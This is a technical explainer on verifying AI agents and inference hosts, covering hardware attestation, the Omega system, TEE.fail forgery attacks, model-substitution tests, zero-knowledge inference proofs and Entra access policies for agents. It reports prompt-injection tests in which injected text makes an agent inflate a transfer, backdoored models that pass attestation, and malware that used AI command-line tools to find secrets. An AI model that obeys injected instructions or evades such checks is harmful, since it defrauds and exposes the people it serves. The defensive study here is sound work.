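A confidential GPU such as NVIDIA's H100 has its own signing key. Before using the GPU, the virtual machine obtains evidence of the GPU's identity, its firmware and whether its confidential mode is on. The two then authenticate each other, agree on session keys and encrypt all traffic between them. The GPU rejects requests that arrive outside this channel. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a reference design in which the virtual machine collects evidence from the CPU and GPU and sends it to a remote verifier, which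 can release secrets such as the key to an encrypted model.

The GPU's own measurements do not identify the model, because the weights reach the GPU as data after it has produced its evidence. The verifier therefore relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to hash the weights file and then load that same file.

| Evidence | Who vouches for the signing key | What the signature covers | What it leaves out |
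|---|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | The TPM's manufacturer | The nonce and the register values | Anything no program measured, and later changes in memory |
| SEV-SNP report | AMD | Initial memory, firmware versions, launch settings and 64 bytes from the virtual machine | Disks and downloads after launch, and whether the 64 bytes are accurate |
| TDX quote | Intel | Initial memory, the four extendable registers and 64 bytes from the virtual machine | Anything no program added to the registers |
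| Nitro document | AWS | The enclave's image and any nonce, key or data it supplies | Data loaded later, and AWS's own conduct |
| GPU evidence | NVIDIA | The GPU's identity, firmware and security mode | The weights, the prompts and which computer the GPU is in |

### Omega: many agents in one confidential machine

Bodea and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, built Omega, a system that runs many agents in a single confidential virtual machine and separates them from one another. They built it because giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine takes a lot of time and hardware. They report that each virtual machine takes about 18 seconds to boot and that AMD's hardware allows about 500 per host. At that limit, 10,000 agents would need at least 20 hosts, even if they had little work to do.

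The threat model assumes the attacker controls the cloud's hypervisor, operating system, drivers, network, storage and scheduling. It also treats models, adapters, tools and other agents as untrusted until Omega has measured them, since they come from different companies. It excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side channels (leaks through indirect signs such as timing).

SEV-SNP lets software inside one virtual machine run at different privilege levels, and the hardware stops less privileged code from reaching the memory of more privileged code. Omega uses three:

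- Level 0 holds the trusted monitor, a small program that contains a virtual TPM. The security processor measures the monitor at launch.
- Level 1 holds the platform, which manages storage and the GPU, and the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their tool calls against a policy.
- Level 2 holds the agents and the service that runs the model. An agent here has no direct network access and can't read the model's weights.

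A virtual TPM is only software, so an agent with enough privilege could rewrite its registers. Running the TPM at level 0 is meant to prevent that.

Developers place agent images, adapters and policies in what the researchers call a trusted registry. The orchestrator fetches and validates these components before it starts an agent. In the researchers' example code, the prompt is part of the agent's program, so deleting the sentence about purchase orders from the invoice agent's prompt would change the measurement of its image. The registry is outside the confidential machine. If an attacker registered an altered image, Omega would measure it correctly, and the user would notice only by comparing the measurement with a reference value from another source.

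Measuring everything for each request would be slow. Omega's differential attestation therefore reuses old measurements and adds only what has changed:

1. During start-up, the monitor loads the firmware and the firmware loads the platform. Omega records both in the virtual TPM and continues only if they match reference values inside the monitor. The platform then verifies the GPU.
2. A user sends a nonce. The platform requests a hardware report that includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's evidence and a hash of a fresh public key.
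3. The user verifies the report, the GPU's evidence and the virtual TPM's measurements, and sets up an encrypted channel. This happens once.
4. When someone first uses an application, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and policy, measures each of them and keeps the results in protected memory.
5. After each request, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the output. It returns a report that combines these with the stored measurements.

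Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. Repeating all of this for 100 requests would take about 43 minutes. If Omega can reuse everything except the measurements of input and output, the total falls to about 46 seconds.

The final report arrives with the answer, after the agent has handled the data. Until then, the user has to trust that the attested platform loaded the right components. The gateway in front of the accounts database would have to obtain the stored measurements earlier, before releasing any records.

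The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result with the required configuration, and no attacker has learned the request or the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's evidence is sound and that the connection to the registry is secure.

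### What the Omega evaluation measured

An Omega agent started in roughly a tenth of a second, about 181 times faster than a separate confidential virtual machine. It also used 10.55 times less memory. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, each turn took 5% to 20% less time with Omega than with one confidential virtual machine per agent. Each turn took 7% longer on average than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter form of isolation that does not protect against the cloud operator. These times do not include calculating measurements.

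The evaluated prototype ran without trusted boot and didn't separate privilege levels. The researchers estimated that the separation would account for no more than 0.03% of the total time, based on about 0.01 milliseconds for a single switch between levels. The speed claims are therefore plausible, but the evaluation didn't test whether the separation would withstand a hostile agent. Differential attestation depends on that separation, because a stored measurement is useful only while no agent can alter the measurement or the component it describes.

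Omega's other defence is the policy check on tool calls. A policy can restrict which functions an agent may call, with which arguments and how many times, or require a person's approval. The invoice agent's €10,000 limit could be written as such a rule. The researchers tested five types of prompt injection on agents using the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without the policies and never with them. In one test, the user asked for a transfer of $125 and the injected text told the agent to add 1,000 to the amount. Omega's policy stopped this by asking the user to confirm, so the protection depended on the user reading the figure.

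Because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies, the zeros are good evidence that Omega enforces its rules but weak evidence that a company would write the right rules for an attack it hadn't seen. Blocking attacks also didn't fully restore the agent's performance. The model made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use, 71.2% with malicious text in its context, and 81% with both the malicious text and the policies active.

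Bodea and colleagues assume that a validated component behaves according to its measurement, and don't try to defend against its later compromise. They therefore list model attestation as the defence against a backdoor, meaning built-in model behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger. Attestation would catch an attacker who swapped the approved model for a backdoored copy. But if the model already had the backdoor when its provider registered it, the measurement would match and Omega would load it. The policy check could still limit the damage, since it applies to every tool call, including those triggered by a backdoor.

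### A customer that verifies its provider

In the invoice example, the party holding the data checks an agent that requests access to it. A customer who sends data to someone else's model can likewise check the provider. *Remote Attestation*, from the AI company Cohere, describes how this works in its hosted service, Model Vault Encrypted.

The customer runs a proxy, a program that all requests to the model pass through. Each confidential virtual machine at the provider's end generates an encryption key pair and includes the public key in its evidence. If the machine uses AMD hardware, the proxy sends it a nonce and appraises the processor's evidence itself, with help from an NVIDIA service for the GPU. If it uses Intel hardware, an Intel service appraises the evidence and issues a token that stays valid for a few minutes, and the proxy checks the token. Cohere calls these two routes the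 background-check and passport models, respectively. The proxy encrypts the customer's request to the attested key only after the checks pass. The network and load balancer in between can't decrypt the request.

The customer also needs to know which measurements to expect. Cohere publishes them in signed releases and says that the code behind them is open source and reproducible, so a customer or an independent party can rebuild it and compare the measurements. Reproducibility helps only if someone competent does this check. The proxy is also Cohere's software, so a cautious customer would need to inspect it too.

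For a company whose agent uses a hosted model, this is much better evidence than a product name and the provider's promise. Cohere lists the measured items as the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy, along with the GPU's firmware and driver, but it doesn't list the weights separately. A customer who needs to know exactly which weights produced an answer would have to find out whether the workload's measurement includes them.

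The two directions can also work together. The invoice agent's machine could verify the model service before sending it an invoice, and the gateway could verify the agent's machine before letting it read the accounts.

### Forged evidence and the vendors' replies

All of these schemes fail if an attacker can obtain a signing key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can do this with equipment costing under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They took attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, they could sign evidence for any SGX or TDX configuration (SGX is Intel's older TEE) on a computer with no TEE protection.

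An attacker could therefore delete the invoice agent's €10,000 limit and still send evidence with the approved prompt's hash and a genuine Intel signature. A fresh nonce would not prevent this, because the attacker can sign it too. The GPU's evidence would not reveal the fraud either. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the checks while running AI workloads without protection. The researchers told SecurityWeek that GPU attestation fails when the confidential virtual machine is compromised, because the virtual machine is its trust anchor.

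On AMD's hardware, however, the researchers extracted signing keys belonging to software inside a confidential virtual machine, not AMD's own attestation key. An attacker could use such a key to impersonate the software that owned it. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

Both vendors responded in October 2025 that they do not promise protection against the attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves unchanged the company's earlier statement, which took the same position. Asad and colleagues regard such attacks as confirmation that the vendors were right to exclude them.

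The vendors had warned of this limit in their documentation before the attack. Chuang and colleagues reply that many services adopted TEEs so that their users would not have to trust whoever operates the machines. The exclusion leaves these users without that protection. Existing machines are also unlikely to be fixed, because Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of current processors through an update.

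The vendors sometimes address attacks that they place outside their threat models. After researchers published an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD added a memory check at start-up, and the attestation report now shows whether the check has run. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on the security processor. AMD again places the attack outside its threat model but provides fixes.

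Attackers can also forge evidence without physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw that can be exploited with software alone. According to Tom's Hardware, it let a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against such a host. Asad and colleagues describe another software-only attack, on the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, in which researchers extracted the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. The researchers could then forge reports for any firmware version, so even a verifier that required recent firmware would have accepted them. A patch has closed the attack's original entry point.

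### Who must still be trusted

Hardware evidence lets the company stop trusting the cloud's hypervisor, its administrators' software and its other customers. The company must still trust the chip's manufacturer to protect its root keys and write firmware without exploitable flaws, and if the agent uses a confidential GPU, it must trust the GPU's manufacturer to do the same. It must also trust whoever computes the reference values to get them right. The code inside the protected machine needs scrutiny too, because it handles the data in readable form and produces the hashes of the weights and the prompt.

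In a cloud data centre, the company with physical access to the machine usually also runs the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP treats that company as untrusted when it operates the software but trusted when it hosts the hardware. One reason to separate the two roles is that a software attack can be launched remotely, while a physical attack needs somebody in the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) makes the related point that machines in guarded data centres resist physical attacks better.

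Verifiers can require this. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, and they suggest a stricter rule that accepts only listed processors known to be in safe places. The rule depends on whoever vouches for the location. It also conflicts with an option AMD offers cloud providers, in which the signing key doesn't reveal which chip produced a report.

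For the invoice agent, the value of the evidence therefore depends on who owns the machine. If the company runs the agent in its own server room, the main physical risk comes from its own staff. If it rents a confidential machine from a large cloud provider, it relies on that provider's physical security, as many companies already do for their other data. If a supplier uses its own agent on its own hardware to collect payment details, the party that might want to cheat also controls the machine. The company could reasonably refuse hardware evidence from such an agent unless it came from a processor in a data centre that the supplier doesn't control.

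## Checking which model is running without trusted hardware

Suppose the company stops running the invoice agent's model and rents it from an inference host, a business that runs open-weight models for its customers. The company still holds the prompt and the tools and can measure both, but it sees only the model's answers, and the host offers no hardware evidence. The host has a motive to cheat, because a smaller model or a more heavily quantised copy costs less to run. To support premise 2, the company can compare the host's answers with those of a reference copy, replay some of its own past requests, or demand a cryptographic proof with each answer.

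### Comparing answers with a reference copy

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a hypothesis test. The advertised model gives each possible answer to a prompt with some probability, and an honest host's answers follow the same probabilities for every prompt. To test this, the company needs samples from the genuine model, either from its own copy or from a provider it trusts.

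In most of their experiments, the researchers replaced a model with a copy of it quantised to 8 bits, a substitution that is hard to detect. They first trained classifiers to recognise a model's style. In earlier work, such classifiers had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80%. When the researchers tested four models against their quantised copies, the classifiers distinguished them with 48% to 52% accuracy, no better than chance.

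Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer. Models gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt with a false identity usually overrode the real one. Quantisation lowered Llama-3-70B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, only from 78.2% to 77.8%. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score on a mathematics benchmark more, from 20.4% to 15.2%. But a host can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

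A more general test collects many answers to the same prompts from both sources and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the host, y and y′ are answers from the reference, and k is the number of positions where two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). If the host and the reference give each answer with the same probability, the result is zero apart from sampling error. To estimate that error, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the result each time.

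For smaller models, this test detected the quantised copy less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from it. It did better on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, which is also how often the test flags an honest host.

Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest signal available from software. Some hosts return these numbers, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. They change with small changes in the weights, but they also varied between GPUs and between versions of the inference software. Four of the eleven providers in the researchers' March 2025 survey did not return them.

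More recent work tries to measure partial substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) audits relays, which resell access to other providers' models. The test builds reference fingerprints for 16 models from ten families and estimates the share of requests a relay sends to a substitute. It still depends on reference endpoints that serve the genuine models.

### SVIP and the model's hidden states

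The company could learn more if the host returned something besides text. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, use hidden states, the numbers that a model computes internally before it chooses a token. Their protocol needs a third party, a platform that connects customers with hosts and has a copy of the model:

1. The platform runs the genuine model on many prompts. It trains one small network to compress the hidden states into a short vector, and another to predict a label from that vector. The label depends on the prompt and a secret.
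2. The platform gives the secret to the customer. The host receives only an encoded form of it.
3. For each prompt, the host returns its answer and the compressed vector, which takes up about 4 KB.
4. The customer computes the correct label from the prompt and the secret, and compares it with the label predicted from the host's vector. The query passes if the two are close enough.

Without the secret, the host could compute the label itself and search for a vector that produces it, an attack that succeeded 99.9% of the time.

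Sun and colleagues tested five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters against six substitutes with at most 7 billion. The check wrongly rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of queries answered by the correct model and accepted fewer than 3% of those answered by a substitute. It took less than 0.01 seconds per query. If both error rates are below 5% and errors are independent, a verdict based on 30 queries will be wrong less than once in 100,000 cases.

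A dishonest host can also train an adapter that makes a small model's hidden states resemble the large model's. The attack needed several hundred prompts under one secret to succeed half the time, so the platform has to change secrets regularly. The researchers estimate that the protocol can handle 80 to 120 million queries before the platform must retrain it, which takes less than 1.5 hours on one GPU.

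The substitutes were all much smaller models, so these results don't show whether SVIP would detect a quantised or fine-tuned copy, whose hidden states should be closer to the original's. The vector also summarises only how the model processed the prompt, so a host could run the genuine model on the prompt, return the correct vector, and use a cheaper model to generate the answer.

### Replaying a random sample of requests

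In a replay check, the company reruns a recorded request on its own copy of the model, with the same settings and random seed, and compares the two answers. This takes about as much compute as the original run, so the company may want to replay only a sample of requests.

If the host substitutes the model on a fraction f of requests, a randomly chosen request is genuine with probability 1 − f. All k replayed requests are genuine with probability (1 − f)^k, so the probability of catching at least one substitution is:

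1 − (1 − f)^k

For f = 5% and k = 60, this probability is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. For f = 1%, the company would need 299 replays to reach 95%.

The formula assumes that the host can't tell which requests the company will check. The company can ensure this by choosing the sample from its ordinary traffic after the answers have arrived. Benchmark questions are less reliable because the host may recognise them in time to answer them with the promised model.

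Random sampling is much weaker against rare substitutions. If an attacker at the host interferes with one invoice in 10,000, 60 random replays have only a 0.6% chance of including an affected invoice. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 replays. The company should therefore replay every request that leads to a large payment, and hold the money until the answers match.

The formula also assumes that genuine answers always match on replay and substituted ones never do. Ordinary inference doesn't meet this condition. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that results change with the GPU program, the number of requests processed together and the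 order of additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later token may then change too.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses its highest-scoring token, doesn't solve this. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts at this setting, the answers never exactly matched those the researchers got from their own copies of the same models.

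The company therefore can't treat one mismatch as proof of cheating and has to count failures instead. For Llama-3.1-70B, SVIP's check wrongly rejects 3.13% of honest queries, so an honest host would fail at least one of 60 checks about 85% of the time. If the host used Llama-2-7B for 5% of requests, the expected failure rate would rise from 3.1% to 7.9%. The company would need about 230 checks to tell these rates apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

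Replay works better if the company feeds the recorded answer back into its own copy and checks each token, because a mismatch at one token then doesn't affect the checks on later ones. The host could also use a fixed hardware and software setup to make inference repeatable. With a closed model, the company has no copy to run, so it would have to ask the provider for a replay. A dishonest provider could run the same substitute model both times.

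### Certificates and replay in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) combines replay with a certificate that binds an agent to its tools. The certificate lists the model's provider and version, and each skill with its version number, hash and permissions. It also sets limits, such as which credentials the agent may use and how many further levels of agents it may authorise.

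Before granting access, the verifier checks every signature back to a trusted root and confirms that no agent has passed on broader rights than it holds. It then hashes the agent's current list of skills and compares the result with the certified hash, so adding a tool blocks access until someone issues a new certificate. Finally, it checks that the request falls within the limits and that nobody has revoked the certificate.

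The hash covers the code of an open-source tool but only the public description of a closed one, so the operator could change a closed tool's code without invalidating the certificate. The certificate also lists the model by name and version, without a hash of its weights. Zhou relies on replay or trusted hardware to check that the named model produced the answer.

For replay, the sender and receiver both sign a record containing hashes of the input and output, and each record includes the hash of the one before. A dishonest agent can't later invent a different input to explain its answer unless the sender colludes. If the agent has promised full reproducibility, the replayed answer must be identical to the original. If it has promised only statistical reproducibility, the share of positions at which the two answers have the same character must reach a threshold.

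Zhou calculates what a series of successful replays proves. If an altered model passes n independent checks, then with confidence 1 − α it fails on at most this fraction of similar prompts:

ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

This is the sampling formula rearranged, with (1 − ε)^n = α. At 99% confidence, 50 successful replays limit the fraction to about 9%, and 200 limit it to 2.3%. The bound covers only how often the models differ, so the company could still lose a lot of money if the remaining 2.3% includes the largest invoices.

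Zhou tested nine models from seven providers at a temperature of zero and found that reproducibility varied widely. On average, 53.8% of characters matched between two answers from the same model and 11.4% between answers from different models. The same-model figure was 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. The measure exaggerates some differences, because one extra word near the start of an answer shifts every later character.

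Zhou reports that the best threshold for this measure was 14.6%, with a Youden's J of 0.572. Youden's J is one minus the sum of the two error rates, so the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to about 43%, which makes a single comparison poor evidence. Zhou recommends fixed seeds and structured outputs such as code, which are easier to reproduce.

The detection results look much stronger. Zhou fine-tuned three open-weight models to contain backdoors and replayed prompts against the originals. Ten prompts were enough to detect about 99% of the substitutions, and the detection rate was at least 90% in every configuration. But the altered models matched their originals on only 5.7% of characters, less than unrelated models matched each other in the reproducibility study. The two experiments used different models and prompts, but the low figure suggests that fine-tuning had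 changed the models a great deal. Zhou leaves open how well the method detects stealthier substitutions.

In a test with five cooperating agents, the checks raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs and detected all seven staged attacks. They added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly 60 seconds, not counting the time needed to replay a model. Only one attack required replay to detect. In it, an agent returned text supplied by the attacker, and none of its characters matched the replayed answer. The checks caught a separate model swap because the agent's configuration named a different model than its certificate did. A host that misreported the model's name would have passed that check.

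Zhou also proves that in a chain of agents, one agent that nobody can replay undermines the verification of every agent after it. Suppose one agent extracts the amount from an invoice and another pays it, and a verifier can replay only the second. Replay can show that the second agent processed the amount correctly, but the amount itself may be false.

### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference lets the company check an answer without rerunning the model. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and attaches a proof to each answer. The proof shows that the committed weights, applied to the given prompt, produce that answer. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights. To verify the proof, the company needs the commitment and a verification program, but no GPU or copy of the weights.

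Checking a large calculation can take much less computation than doing it, because random tests expose errors. To check a claim that multiplying matrices A and B gives C, the checker can choose a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for computing the full product the standard way. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, a false C passes with probability at most 1/p. Modern proof systems extend this idea to the whole model, using a commitment to prevent the host from changing its numbers after it sees the random test.

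Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model and another that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Proofs on ordinary processors remain slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, took about 526 seconds for 16 tokens.

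Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, are much faster on GPUs, and each runs on a single GPU. Anthropic built FlashProve with academic and industry partners (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026), and Solberg built Sable.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
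| Longest context tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Verification | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
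| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random sampling | No | Yes |

The two overhead ratios aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve is compared with a widely used inference engine and Sable with its own integer engine. Progress is still clear. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model.

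Both systems prove an integer version of the model, which avoids the rounding problem but changes some answers. Sable's integer model chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions in one test. Its task scores were less affected, staying within 1.7 percentage points of the original's on two benchmarks for two Qwen3 models. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, for FlashProve, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest host that runs the usual floating-point model would therefore fail the strict check. The host would have to serve the integer version, or the company would have to accept a rule that allows some deviation.

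The company should also check what each proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks only one generated token per request, though it can check every token in the reply. Solberg points out that FlashProve still accepts a reply that the host has cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop, but its proofs leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. The leak doesn't matter for the invoice agent, because its model is open-weight.

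If a model is open-weight, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published file. With a closed model, the company can verify only that the same committed weights produced each answer. It needs someone else, such as an outside evaluator, to confirm that the commitment matches a model that has passed their tests.

Faster methods give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all of the model's intermediate values, then reveals only the values along sampled paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. Because the company checks only the paths it samples, the earlier arithmetic applies, and a change confined to a few values could easily go undetected.

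Full proofs may already be affordable for the invoice agent. According to Solberg, proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so 1,000 invoices a day would cost $64. The proof takes about a minute and a half, which is too long for a conversation but acceptable for a supplier payment. The company could reduce the cost by requesting proofs only for answers that would send money, as long as the host saves what it needs to produce the proofs later.

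## Deciding access from verified configuration

Accurate evidence about the invoice agent does not protect the accounts database if agents can also get in without sending evidence. Premise 3 is that every route to the resource goes through the access decision. That decision must also depend on the agent's measurements, but many access systems base it on something else.

A company that runs its agent on a confidential machine can already make access depend on measurements. AWS and Microsoft both offer services that release a decryption key only after checking the machine's evidence. Microsoft's Conditional Access for agents can't do this directly because it has no condition for an agent's model, prompt or tools.

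### Identities, labels and measurements

An access rule can use an agent's identity, its measurements or a label. A label is a description that an administrator attaches to the identity, such as "approved for finance".

| Basis of the decision | What the gateway learns | What makes it change |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent holds a particular private key | Someone replaces or revokes the key |
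| Label | An administrator gave the agent this description | An administrator edits the description |
| Measurement | The machine loaded components with these hashes | A component changes and the machine measures it again |

Like the invoice agent's certificate, its label stays the same if someone alters the prompt. Only a new measurement would differ.

Labels and measurements both depend on human judgement, since an administrator has to approve a label and reviewers have to approve a reference value. But the reference value covers only the exact prompt and model the reviewers saw, while the label covers whatever runs under the agent's name.

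### How an agent gets a token from Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra ID is the identity service behind Conditional Access. Before an agent can open a protected resource, such as a file or a company database, it must request an access token from Entra. Microsoft explains that each token has one subject, the identity that receives it, and one audience, the resource it is for. Entra evaluates the company's policies whenever it issues or refreshes a token, and some resources can also react to certain events in near real time.

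The subject determines which policies apply. If a clerk asks the invoice agent to look up a supplier, the agent exchanges the clerk's token for one the database accepts, and the clerk remains the subject. When the agent runs overnight with nobody signed in, it requests a token under its own identity. An administrator can also give an agent its own user account, with a mailbox and access to chat, and that account becomes the subject. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* lists what a policy can test when the subject is an agent.

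| How the agent gets access | Subject of the token | What a policy can test | What a policy can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a user's behalf | The user | The user's risk, sign-in and location | Block, grant, or ask the user for further proof |
| Under its own identity | The agent identity | The agent's risk level | Block |
| Through its own user account | The account | The agent's risk level and, on managed computers, the device and network | Block, or require a compliant device or network |

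According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, when an agent acts for a user, the policy's location condition applies to where the user signs in. A policy that admits only requests from the company's offices would therefore let the clerk's request through even if the agent ran on an unknown server abroad.

The three kinds of access also need separate policies. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records two clarifications. Policies for agent identities don't cover requests that agents make on behalf of users, and policies for users don't cover agents' user accounts, even if the administrator selects all users. An invoice agent that uses all three kinds of access could therefore be blocked when using one but allowed when using another.

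Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent if no policy is in place. In November 2026, it recommended a policy that blocks all agent identities except those the organisation has approved, and advised administrators to run the policy first in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked.

### Attributes and blueprints

Approving agents one at a time becomes impractical as their number grows, so Entra lets administrators tag them with custom security attributes. In an example from Microsoft's *Deploy Attribute-Based Conditional Access Policies for Agents*, an agent's approval status can be HR_Approved or Finance_Approved, each resource has a department label, and a policy blocks every agent whose approval doesn't match the resource's department. If the company tags the invoice agent Finance_Approved and the accounts database Finance, the agent can request a token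 for the database, but an agent approved only for HR can't.

These attributes limit the damage that a compromised HR agent can do, and they keep out new agents that nobody has reviewed. But they are labels, and Microsoft's *Create Custom Security Attributes for Agent and Resource Classification* describes assigning them as an administrative action. Entra reads the label Finance_Approved from its directory and doesn't compare it with the agent's model or prompt. The invoice agent would still be labeled Finance_Approved after an attacker raised its payment limit to €1 million.

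Administrators can also write a policy for an agent identity blueprint, the template from which Entra creates agent identities. The policy applies to every identity created from the blueprint, including future ones. A match therefore shows which template an identity came from, but not which prompt the agent has loaded, even though Microsoft describes a blueprint as defining an agent's "configuration and governance model". Microsoft acknowledges a similar limit in its advice on whether agents authenticate their users, which the directory can't observe directly because it happens in the agent's host.

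A company could build its own link between the label and a measurement. Software can edit attributes through Microsoft Graph, Entra's programming interface, so a verifier could set Finance_Approved when the agent passes attestation and remove it when the agent fails. But a token issued before the failure may keep working until it expires. The attribute also belongs to the identity, so if two copies of the agent share an identity and an attacker alters one, both get access when the unaltered copy passes.

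### Risk levels and compliant devices

Entra also assigns agents a risk level by comparing their activity with a baseline. Microsoft lists six signals: access to unfamiliar resources, a spike in sign-ins, failed attempts to reach a resource, sign-ins on behalf of a risky user, an administrator's confirmation that the agent is compromised, and activity that matches known attack patterns. None of them is based on an examination of the model, prompt or tools. Microsoft classes all six as offline, so they don't run during sign-in.

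An invoice agent with an altered prompt might query its usual database at its usual rate but pay the wrong accounts, and the first three signals would not reveal the change. But risk levels do cover some cases that measurements miss. If a thief uses the agent's credentials to try one resource after another, the failed attempts can raise the agent's risk level while the real agent's measurements remain correct.

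Device compliance is the closest Entra comes to a measured condition. In June 2026 Microsoft announced that administrators could require a compliant device for agents' user accounts. The check works only for Windows 365 Cloud PCs for Agents, which are virtual Windows computers enrolled in Intune, Microsoft's device management service. An agent that runs directly in the cloud has no device to check, so a policy that requires a compliant device always blocks it.

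A Cloud PC's compliance is useful evidence about that computer. Microsoft resets each one after every session, so malware from one task shouldn't survive into the next. But agents use these computers as a tool, and an agent's model and prompt may be on a different machine. Entra Diff's log, which runs to November 2026, includes updates on attributes, device compliance, network locations and risk, but no new condition that checks a model, a prompt or a list of tools.

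### Resources that agents reach with an API key

An Entra policy applies only to resources that require an Entra token. Microsoft warns that an agent using an API key, a fixed string that works for whoever holds it, bypasses Conditional Access. An old database password left in the invoice agent's settings would also bypass it.

This gap is probably common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Servers that companies run internally may differ. The paper also describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a package for software developers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. The malicious code used AI command-line programs already installed on those machines to help search for secrets. Any local program could read the stored tokens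 and keys.

To close the gap, the company has to take the database password away from the agent. A broker, a separate program that holds the password, can receive the agent's request, have a verifier check the agent's evidence, and query the database itself. The company then changes the password and configures the database to accept connections only from the broker. It can test this by trying to connect with the correct password from a machine other than the broker's.

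Ganesan proposes a fuller version of this arrangement, which nobody has yet built in full. A program called the Agent Authenticator runs with separate privileges from the agent and keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware. The agent's model can request an action but can't choose which service the signature is for, because the surrounding software reads that from the live connection. A person signs a mandate listing the permitted services and actions, and approves risky actions individually. If a service accepts only older kinds of token, the Authenticator can get one through a broker without exposing it to the model.

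The design also gives every agent an assurance level from 0, for keys held in ordinary software, to 3, for keys in a TEE that isolates the agent's code and measures the surrounding software. A service could require level 2 and human approval before an agent publishes a package. But the level mainly describes how well the hardware protects the key. Two invoice agents with different payment limits could both reach level 3, so the company would also need to check their measurements.

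### Keeping the data encrypted until the evidence passes

Key release protects the data even if an agent gets around the gateway. The company encrypts the resource, and a key service releases the key only after accepting the agent's evidence. For the suppliers' bank details, the process could work as follows.

1. The company encrypts the bank details with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a master key that stays inside the key service.
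2. The company writes a policy for the master key that names the measurement of the approved agent.
3. The agent's enclave creates a key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation document.
4. The agent sends this document and the encrypted data key to the key service.
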